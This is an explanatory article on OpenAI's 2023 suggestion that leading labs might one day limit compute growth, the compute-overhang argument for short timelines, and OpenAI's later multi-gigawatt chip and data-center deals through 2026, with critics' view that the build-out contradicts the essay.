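# OpenAI's 2023 suggestion to limit compute growth and its later build-out of chips and data centers

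## What OpenAI wrote in 2023 about compute and the speed of AI progress

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 February 2023 it published "Planning for AGI and beyond", an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree on how fast the computing power used to create new models may grow. In a note, he added that AGI would be safer if it came soon, partly because there would be less spare computing power available to speed up later progress.

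OpenAI has since become one of the world's largest buyers of computing capacity, much of it through Stargate, a data-center program it announced in January 2025. Altman wrote that year that the build-out would be "the coolest and most important infrastructure project ever". People who follow the company disagree about whether its purchases fit its 2023 essay, and much of the disagreement is about what OpenAI committed to in it.

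### OpenAI and its computers in early 2023

OpenAI published the essay about three months after it released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a study by the bank UBS that Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its investors could earn only a capped return. In January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Microsoft would invest several billion dollars more over several years. Microsoft also built specialized supercomputers for OpenAI's research, and Microsoft (2023) promised to spend more on them.

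"Compute" means the computing work that AI chips do. People measure it in arithmetic operations, numbers of chips or, for whole data centers, gigawatts of electrical power. Models have tended to get better as developers have used more of it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company took this lesson seriously around 2017, when several of its projects kept improving as it scaled them up, and then sought much more compute than it had planned on. Other developers did the same. The compute used to train AI models rose roughly a hundred-millionfold between 2010 and early 2024, according to *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, a February 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete.

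Developers use compute in different ways, and the differences matter for understanding the essay. Training compute goes into producing one model, including the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Research compute includes both training runs and the many experiments that lead up to them. Inference compute goes into running a finished model, for instance each time someone asks ChatGPT a question.

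Training and inference differ greatly in scale. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, guessed that OpenAI needed about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and that about eight chips can run it. But much of the hardware can do either job, so a company can move it from one to the other. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a lab whose total stock of chips starts to grow more slowly can keep multiplying its training compute by five each year for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of the stock.

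### The sentence on limits

Much of the essay is about how to release AI. OpenAI's policy, usually called iterative deployment, is to release increasingly strong models so that the company and everyone else can learn from each one while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is "better than a sudden one". The sentence on compute comes later, in a paragraph about audits and public standards.

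OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a time might come when outsiders should review a developer's plans before it trains a new system, and when the leading projects should reach an agreement to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Nearly every phrase in this statement is qualified.

OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it "may be important" to limit compute growth and to get independent review before training. It gave no date and named no event or measurement that would show the point had come. It stated the other proposals in the same paragraph more firmly, writing that it is important for labs like itself to submit to independent audits before they release new systems, for public standards to settle when a lab should stop a training run, and for major governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale. The difference in wording looks deliberate, though it could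 also just reflect how far off the compute limit and the review before training seemed in February 2023.

Less than a month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), that quoted OpenAI's sentence in full and added, "We agree. That point is now." The letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people signed it. This went further than OpenAI's suggestion, since a pause means no growth at all in the largest runs. Altman was not among the first signatories, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quotes his complaint that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In July 2026 OpenAI again placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future",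 in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The limit would also require "the most advanced efforts" to "agree", so if OpenAI's rivals refused, OpenAI would have no agreement to keep. Altman did not name these efforts or propose anyone to check on them. He came closest to a one-sided promise on a different subject, when he reminded readers that OpenAI's charter has a clause about helping other organizations with safety, instead of racing them, late in the development of AGI.

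A limit on the "rate of growth" of compute slows the increase but does not stop it. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the pace in Epoch AI's example, and the leading labs agreed to only double it each year, the largest training run after three years would use 8 times as much compute as today's instead of 125 times. That would be a severe restriction by industry standards, but a lab that obeyed it would still need more chips every year.

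The last phrase, "compute used for creating new models", probably matters most for what came later. It most naturally means research compute, which excludes inference and the purchase of chips and data centers as such. A company could therefore sign any number of hardware contracts and stay within the limit, provided it used the extra chips to serve customers. Altman did not specify whether the limit would cover failed experiments or the use of one model to produce training material for another.

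In this sentence, OpenAI conceded that compute for new models could grow too fast for safety, and that competing labs might then have to act together. It did not promise to slow down, give a number or a date, offer to restrain itself without a deal, or limit how much computing capacity it might buy.

Near the end of the essay, OpenAI made a firmer statement about AI that can speed up its own development. It wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe" and that coordination among the leading efforts to "slow down at critical junctures" would "likely be important". It added that even if researchers did not need the extra time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, society might need it to adapt. This passage does not mention compute, but it helps explain the earlier sentence, because a limit on compute growth is one way for several labs to slow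 down together.

### The note on timelines and takeoff

OpenAI's reason for haste appears in a note to *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, captured OpenAI's page in March 2026. Its copy has a note marker in the text and an October 2025 notice that the information about OpenAI's corporate structure is out of date. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, has a full copy with the notes, titled *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. It lists Altman as the sole author and names the people who reviewed drafts, including Jack Clark of the rival lab Anthropic, the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board.

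Altman's note describes four possible worlds, because timelines could be short or long and takeoff could be slow or fast. "Timelines" are how long it takes until AGI exists. "Takeoff speed" is how fast AI then goes from about human level to far beyond it. Some people expect that to take years and others days.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | AGI comes soon and stronger systems follow gradually. "Many of us" at OpenAI thought this the safest case. | AGI comes soon and far stronger systems follow almost at once. |
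| Long timelines | AGI comes late and stronger systems follow gradually. | AGI comes late and far stronger systems follow almost at once. |

Altman had used the same grid the month before in an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he says a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff is the safest, and that it is the one he most hopes for and the one he thinks is coming.

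The reason to prefer a slow takeoff is that it leaves more time to study powerful systems while they exist and to adjust to them. The preference for short timelines is harder to understand. If people could choose, a slow takeoff on a long timeline would seem better than one on a short timeline, because the transition would be just as gradual and they would have extra years to prepare. The argument for short timelines therefore depends on a slow takeoff being more likely if AGI comes early. Altman gave two reasons for favoring short timelines. They seem "more amenable to coordination", and they should bring a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

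He did not argue for the point about coordination, but another of his notes offers some support. In it, he calls it lucky that "creating AGI will require huge amounts of compute", since the world will then know who is working on it. A few large, visible projects are easier to coordinate than many small, hidden ones, and there are more likely to be only a few if AGI comes soon. Obsolete dismissed the point about coordination as "far from obvious". A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy accepted that short timelines help coordination, but only if the labs really try to coordinate. The commenter thought the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination worse.

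The point about overhang needs a definition, and there is no agreed one. The author of *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked friends what the term meant and got several different answers. In the older sense, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* sets out, there is an overhang if plenty of hardware already exists by the time someone writes the software for powerful AI. People could then divert the hardware to the new software, and the first such system would soon be one of many copies. That is a claim about inference. In its later post AI Impacts used the term mainly for training: an overhang exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, above all by scaling up their training runs. What the two senses share is compute that someone could quickly turn to making or running stronger AI but has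 not, so that capabilities could jump once someone does. (OpenAI now also uses "capability overhang" for something different, the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, as in OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*.)

Obsolete explains the link between AGI timelines and takeoff speed in terms of the supply of chips, which become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If AGI arrives early, the first system will probably take about as much compute as anyone can afford. Improving it or running many more copies would then require chips that nobody has made yet, so the supply of chips would limit the speed of takeoff. If AGI arrives after another decade of chip-making, the chips for the next several steps may already be in data centers.

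Within days, a reader in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, titled *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, pointed out that labs in 2023 could still spend a lot more on compute. If AGI came very soon, before they had done so, the overhang would be large, which is the opposite of what Altman wrote. Another reader replied that Altman probably had a delay in mind, since chips might improve so much during a ten-year halt in AGI work that a small cluster or even a laptop could run AGI.

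The exchange ended by distinguishing two kinds of ten-year timeline. In the first, researchers work steadily but need ten years to reach AGI, so they use new chips as they arrive. In the second, researchers stop work, unused chips accumulate, and AGI follows almost as soon as work resumes. Altman's reasoning is much stronger against the second than against the first. It therefore supports not halting more than it supports hurrying, unless one also thinks that AGI depends on a sudden insight that could come at any time. In that case, it is better for the insight to come while chips are scarce.

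A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* offered another reading, separating the overhang before AGI from the one after it. The overhang after AGI is the gap between how intelligent the first AGI is and how intelligent a better design could be with the same training compute, once AI has helped improve the algorithms. The commenter thought shorter timelines straightforwardly shrink this gap, and guessed that Altman might have meant this. People in these discussions could only guess, because the note's argument is one sentence long.

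Under either reading, the note is related to the case for iterative deployment. In the Loizos interview, Altman defended releasing ChatGPT, which he described as weak and imperfect, by arguing that the alternative was to release several years of progress at once, with no time for society to adjust. Together, the two arguments can be called the overhang rationale, the idea that building and releasing AI early is safer because it leaves less unused potential for a sudden jump later. The essay also contains a reason not to rely on this rationale too heavily. OpenAI expected a transition driven by AI accelerating its own progress to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", even if it began slowly.

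### The May 2023 proposal to cap capability

On 22 May 2023 Altman returned to the subject of limits in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote about AI dramatically more capable than AGI, and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wanted some coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to do this. Major governments could set up a joint project that included many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organization, that growth in capability at the frontier should be "limited to a certain rate per year".

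The organization would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. It would have authority over any project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. The three wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making this workable. Companies could voluntarily begin to adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold would not need licenses or audits.

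In February, OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of compute. The later proposal would limit the growth of capability instead, and mostly just monitor compute. Compute is easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and megawatts, but a lab that finds better algorithms can build a stronger model without using more of it. A limit on capability would cover that improvement, provided everyone accepted some way of measuring capability, and the later proposal did not include one. It was also no more specific than the February suggestion about when the limit should begin or what the yearly rate should be.

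The post ends by arguing against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. It says that the benefits are enormous, that "the cost to build it decreases each year", and that the number of organizations building it is rising fast. Stopping it would therefore, according to the post, take something like "a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The falling cost bears on both of the February ideas. It gives a reason to hurry that does not depend on overhang, because the longer a careful lab waits, the more other organizations will be able to build superintelligence. It also makes inspection less effective over time, because inspectors can tell who is building AGI only as long as building it takes a conspicuous amount of hardware. They would probably keep track of the largest projects, whose training runs keep growing, and gradually lose track of those that follow a few years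 behind.

### How the limit and the reason for haste conflict

Within three months, OpenAI published a possible limit twice and a reason for haste once, and it never explained how they fit together. They could fit together if labs moved quickly while chips were scarce and the leading projects few, then slowed down together once the systems became dangerous. AI Impacts gives a reason to prefer that order. An extra month helps safety researchers more near the end, when they have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. The phrase "slow down at critical junctures" reads naturally as the second half of such a plan.

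The second half is difficult because it depends on cooperation among companies that raced each other during the first. The overhang argument also counts against it, because holding back training is a standard way to create an overhang. AI Impacts calls a cap on training compute "the most central example" of a policy that might create one.

According to AI Impacts, the later jump would happen only if the cap ended suddenly or someone evaded it, and the labs could then catch up with where they would have been. Full catch-up is unlikely, since a lab learns from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 operations will go better for a lab that did one of 10^27 the year before. A lab under a cap would also miss out on some of the revenue, staff and AI research tools that progress would have brought it. But some catch-up is likely, and AI Impacts lists several ways a cap could end suddenly,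 including a court ruling, an expiry date and alarm about a foreign rival. It prefers a ceiling that rises gradually to one that ends after a while. By that standard, OpenAI's "rate of growth" wording is better than the six-month pause in the open letter, because a limit on growth is a ceiling that rises.

The size of the possible jump depends on how many chips the labs have. Suppose the labs in the example above, which double their training compute each year instead of multiplying it by five, keep buying chips at the old pace and use the surplus to serve customers. If the agreement broke down after three years, they could immediately scale up their largest runs almost sixteenfold. If they had also slowed their chip purchases, they could scale up much less. The February sentence covers only the compute used for new models, so it would permit the stockpile that OpenAI gives as a reason to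 worry in a note to the same essay.

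## What OpenAI has bought and promised to buy since

The computers OpenAI used needed about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts two years later. By then, Altman had put the company's commitments for the coming years at about 30 gigawatts. Most of that capacity has not been built yet. OpenAI has signed contracts for some of it and only preliminary agreements for other parts, and it has already dropped or reworked some of its plans.

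An announced deal may only be a plan by two companies to sign a contract. A contracted deal obliges OpenAI to pay, though often only after a partner delivers a finished data center. Operating capacity is what OpenAI can use today. Some gigawatt figures cover only the computers ("IT power"), while others cover the whole site, including cooling. At two of OpenAI's sites in Texas, the whole-site figure is more than 40% higher than the IT power figure.

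### The deals of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, a year after OpenAI's essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors about putting as much as $7 trillion into expanding the world's chip production. No deal on that scale followed.

The large public announcements began with Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published on 21 January, described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years in American data centers for OpenAI. The initial investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud computing company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The investors promised to start deploying $100 billion at once but were still working on the definitive agreements. OpenAI has since described the goal as securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029.

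Oracle became the main supplier. In July 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, which took Stargate past 5 of its planned 10 gigawatts, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. The contract is worth about $300 billion.

Three agreements with chip companies followed within a month. On 22 September OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. That money would go to OpenAI, so it is not part of what OpenAI promised to spend. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted at the time that the two companies still needed a definitive agreement. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* that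 Nvidia had invested $30 billion by early 2026, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this "might be the last" investment before OpenAI went public.

On 6 October AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips. It also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as the chips went into use. A week later OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. They had signed a term sheet, an outline of a contract, for the racks that hold the chips. OpenAI now has at least one chip of its own, Jalapeño, which it designed for inference. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the chip's first test results.

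OpenAI's other big contracts are with cloud companies, which rent out their own computers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this will pay for about 7 gigawatts. OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November, and later additions raised it to about $138 billion. Its agreements with CoreWeave, a smaller company that specializes in AI chips, are worth up to $22.4 billion.

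Adding up the gigawatts in these announcements would give too high a total, because a gigawatt of Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center can count toward OpenAI's deals with both companies.

### The $1.4 trillion total and the cut to $600 billion

In the autumn of 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to an anonymous source in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Tangermann interpreted this as a cut of more than half to OpenAI's commitments.

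The cut was probably smaller than it looks, because the two totals cover different periods. The larger total covers the eight years from late 2025 to 2033, and OpenAI's bills will be largest toward the end. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, estimated that the agreements OpenAI had disclosed by November 2026 would cost $614 billion by 2030 and that yearly spending would peak only in 2031, at $184 billion, according to a Chinese news report, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). With contracts like these, OpenAI could give a total of about $600 billion to 2030 and a far larger one to 2033 without canceling anything. But it also gave up some plans in early 2026, including an extension of its main site in Texas.

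In July, about five months after giving the lower figure, OpenAI raised its projected spending to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that an investor presentation from the same month put the compute bill at $856 billion. Moerdler's estimate is lower than both, presumably because it leaves out deals that OpenAI has yet to sign or disclose.

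### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's largest site is still a plan. On 17 August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts at the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. It expects to have the first 0.8 gigawatts ready in 2028 and to finish in 2032. The rest of the site needs new power plants and transmission lines, and the whole project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

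OpenAI gives this site's IT power as 8 gigawatts, which is the figure to compare with its existing capacity. Some reports call it a 10-gigawatt site. The 10 in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) comes from the new energy infrastructure that will support the site, and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* also gives 10 gigawatts as new generation. According to Newsday, the US Department of Energy had earlier described both the data center and its power plants as 10 gigawatts. That could also be right if the department was counting the whole site, since 8 gigawatts of computers could easily need another 2 for cooling and other equipment.

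Nvidia agreed to compensate SB Energy if OpenAI gives up its lease and nobody else wants the site. SB Energy could then sell the site, and Nvidia would make up the lost value, up to $105 billion, as Deutscher explains. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says that Nvidia will "spend as much as $105 billion", but most of this is the guarantee, which Nvidia may never have to pay. Nvidia is certain to spend only the $1.5 billion it is investing in SB Energy.

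Nvidia limited the guarantee to the first 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts, with an option to extend it to the rest, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. The remaining 3.75 gigawatts are therefore much less certain, although OpenAI's headline figure includes them.

### TensorWave and the pledges to host communities

In November 2026 TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses only AMD chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. It expects to switch on the first part in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). The companies did not publish a price. The deal is a contract with a delivery date for part of the 6 gigawatts in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with AMD, so it does not increase OpenAI's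 announced total.

Earlier that month, OpenAI made several promises to communities that host its data centers. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters had approved dozens of local measures against such projects. OpenAI said it would pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, protect other customers from the cost of canceled projects, and use less power when grid demand is high. It also promised not to ask local officials for general non-disclosure agreements, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

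OpenAI's promise to cover power costs applies to future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). OpenAI rents nearly all its capacity, so the promise leaves out a lot. In Ohio, for instance, SB Energy pays for the grid upgrades under a separate promise. None of the pledges limits how much OpenAI builds. Local opposition might limit it, and the pledges are partly an attempt to reduce that opposition.

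The table lists the main agreements and how far each had got by November 2026.

| Date and partner | Announced | Contracted | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Stargate program | $500 billion over four years; 10 GW in the US by 2029 | More than 10 GW "secured" by April 2026 | About 0.8 GW at Abilene, Texas |
| July 2025, Oracle (part of Stargate) | 4.5 GW beyond Abilene | About $300 billion | Nothing at Shackelford, the second Texas site, as of July 2026 |
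| September 2025, Nvidia | At least 10 GW; up to $100 billion for OpenAI | Letter of intent; Nvidia had invested $30 billion by early 2026 | Not published |
| October 2025, AMD | 6 GW | Supply agreement, with AMD shares as an incentive | Not published |
| October 2025, Broadcom | 10 GW | Term sheet for the racks | Not published |
| October 2025, Microsoft | $250 billion | $250 billion | Not published |
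| November 2025, Amazon | $38 billion | About $138 billion after later additions | Not published |
| 2025, CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | The same, as a maximum with no guaranteed minimum | Not published |
| August 2026, SB Energy (Ohio) | About 8 GW | 20-year lease; payments start as each part is finished | None until 2028 |
| November 2026, TensorWave (part of the AMD deal) | 0.457 GW | Six years, price not published | None until 2027 |

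### How binding the contracts are

OpenAI's signed contracts total $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That is a little over half of the $1.4 trillion. The total counts contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never reach. Deals with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave make up about $710 billion of it, so the large chip agreements of 2025 add little or nothing.

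Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $730 billion OpenAI could avoid paying, because most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms. Anthropic had to disclose much more when it applied to sell shares to the public. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes even if it does not use the computers. It marks none of OpenAI's contracts as non-cancelable, but OpenAI may have similar obligations that it has not had to disclose.

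OpenAI describes its contracts as flexible. In January, Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals" and prefers working with partners to owning data centers. In July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) added that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead. Friar was writing partly to reassure people who worried about the size of the spending, but the Ohio lease fits the description, because OpenAI pays nothing there until SB Energy delivers finished capacity. Moerdler assumed that OpenAI would also pay most of its other bills on delivery.

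Under these arrangements, OpenAI's partners put up much of the money and take on much of the early risk. They borrow, buy land and chips, and build, relying on OpenAI's promise to pay rent later. OpenAI can therefore change its mind about a site more easily than one would expect from the headline numbers. If it did, the chips could still be used.

In early 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the additional 0.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). As long as computing power is scarce, a smaller order from OpenAI mostly changes who gets the chips.

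### What is operating

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was using about 2% of the computing capacity it had secured. On 29 April it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, having added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. A week earlier Oracle had written that 200 megawatts were operating at Abilene, then the only working Stargate site in the country.

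Epoch AI tracks the Abilene site using satellite pictures, regulatory filings and company statements, and its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 103 megawatts of IT power for each of the eight buildings. One building was running in September 2025 and two by the end of that year. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six, with a total of 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts, but Oracle had not given a date for them. The campus and its chips cost about $31 billion, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there.

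These estimates can be wrong by a few months. In mid-April Epoch AI thought four buildings were already running. After Oracle's post, it revised the count back to two and moved its date for the last pair from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. The 618-megawatt figure is the most reliable because Oracle gave it to its own investors.

In April there were six other American sites under the Stargate name. Five, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, total about 8 gigawatts of whole-site power, and Epoch AI expected them all to be complete by the end of 2028. The largest of these Texas sites, in Shackelford County, had no computers running in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. The sixth site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory and will probably have less than 0.3 gigawatts of computing. Lordstown has banned further data centers.

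Several of these projects have had trouble. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, finished the first two buildings in a year. That was faster than any other project measured in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, which sells data on such projects. But faults in the power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Crusoe had planned to finish the next two buildings in March 2026. Epoch AI thinks they started operating in late May, but Cleanview found that they were still not online in June. In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a gas pipeline that one site was relying on, and Cleanview thinks further objections could delay the project by years.

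Electricity is the cause of much of this. Connecting a large data center to the grid can take up to seven years in some places, so OpenAI's partners decided to build their own gas power plants. According to Cleanview, this has been both slow and expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with a usual $9 billion to $11 billion for the building alone. Amazon used grid power to provide Anthropic with a site of more than 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when OpenAI's Abilene site had about a fifth as much.

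However, Stargate is a poor guide to OpenAI's total capacity. At the end of 2025, Abilene supplied about 0.2 of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. The rest came from ordinary cloud contracts, chiefly with Microsoft and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI does not track those sites under OpenAI's name. OpenAI's capacity could therefore still grow very fast even if the company misses its Stargate dates.

### How fast OpenAI's compute has grown

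OpenAI is the only leading lab to have published its capacity year by year. Friar gave the power figures below in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them into "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The spending figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). All the figures cover research and inference together.

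| | Power at end of year | H100-equivalents at end of year | Spending on cloud compute during year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | not published | not published | about $50 billion committed |

Power grew 9.5-fold in two years, or about 3.1 times a year. Computing power grew faster, by about 4.1 times a year, because newer chips do more work for each watt. The early figures are small and rounded, so the growth rate is approximate. If "0.2" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, power grew between 2.7 and 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI puts the chance that OpenAI's figures are for IT power at 90%. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending gives almost the same computing power for the end of 2025.

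OpenAI's total power for 2026 can only be estimated from its spending, which is roughly three times what it spent in 2025. If power also tripled, OpenAI would end the year with about 5.7 gigawatts, an increase of 3.8. Abilene provided about 0.6 gigawatts of that increase, so most of it would have to come from other sites.

If the labs had made an agreement like the one the 2023 essay suggested, and it had let each lab double its compute every year, it would have limited OpenAI to 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, less than half of what the company had. This assumes the agreement covered all of OpenAI's compute, not only the compute for new models.

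OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than the industry's. It rose about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the most recent year for which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a figure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI still had only about a tenth of the world's working AI capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents.

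Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges of the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. Anthropic's compute grew faster than OpenAI's during 2025, increasing 5.7-fold from about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

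Anthropic is still catching up with OpenAI. Its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and that spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It is also signing contracts quickly. In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its deals at $517 billion, and by mid-November AIStockWire counted $671.5 billion, only 8% less than OpenAI's total. Google and Meta own most of the computers they use, so a list of contracts is a poor guide to their plans.

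OpenAI probably cannot keep tripling its spending. Tripling from $50 billion in 2026 would mean spending $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028, which would take it past its planned total of $600 billion for 2030 two years early. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, it implies growth of about 45% a year. The later figure of $750 billion implies about 57%. The contracts OpenAI has already disclosed imply slower growth. In the estimate that 杨 reported, spending peaks at $184 billion in 2031, which is growth of 30% a year from $50 billion in 2026.

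Compute should grow faster than spending because better chips give OpenAI more compute per dollar. OpenAI could also expand its plans again, as it did in July. But under its current plans, its fastest growth is already happening, and the large totals it has announced for later years would come from slower growth on a much larger base.

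## The view that the build-out contradicts the 2023 reasoning

Critics began accusing OpenAI of contradicting its 2023 essay almost a year before the company announced Stargate. In February 2024, news broke that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. A day later Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, argued that the plan undercut the safety strategy Altman had published a year earlier.

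### Lovely's argument

Lovely built on things Altman had written himself. His argument has four steps:

1. A slower takeoff is safer, because people get more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.
2. Takeoff is slower if there is less spare compute when AGI arrives.
3. Expanding chip production increases the compute that will be available when AGI arrives.
4. Altman's chip plan therefore makes takeoff faster and, by his own account, more dangerous.

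Altman wrote the first two steps, so he can't easily reject them. Lovely supplied the third, which matters only if the supply of chips limits the speed of takeoff. Lovely thought this likely but did not argue for it at length.

In his 2023 note, Altman accepted short timelines in exchange for a slow takeoff. Lovely reported that many people in AI safety think extra compute both brings AGI sooner and speeds up the takeoff that follows. On the four-way grid in Altman's note, this is a move towards short timelines with a fast takeoff, the combination that leaves people the least time to prepare.

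In another passage, Altman had written that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models, but that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. Lovely also objected that cheaper compute speeds up AI development without necessarily improving understanding. Training a stronger model at least gives a lab something new to study, while a chip factory doesn't until someone uses the chips, which careless labs can buy too.

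Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chip-making equipment. He asked Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

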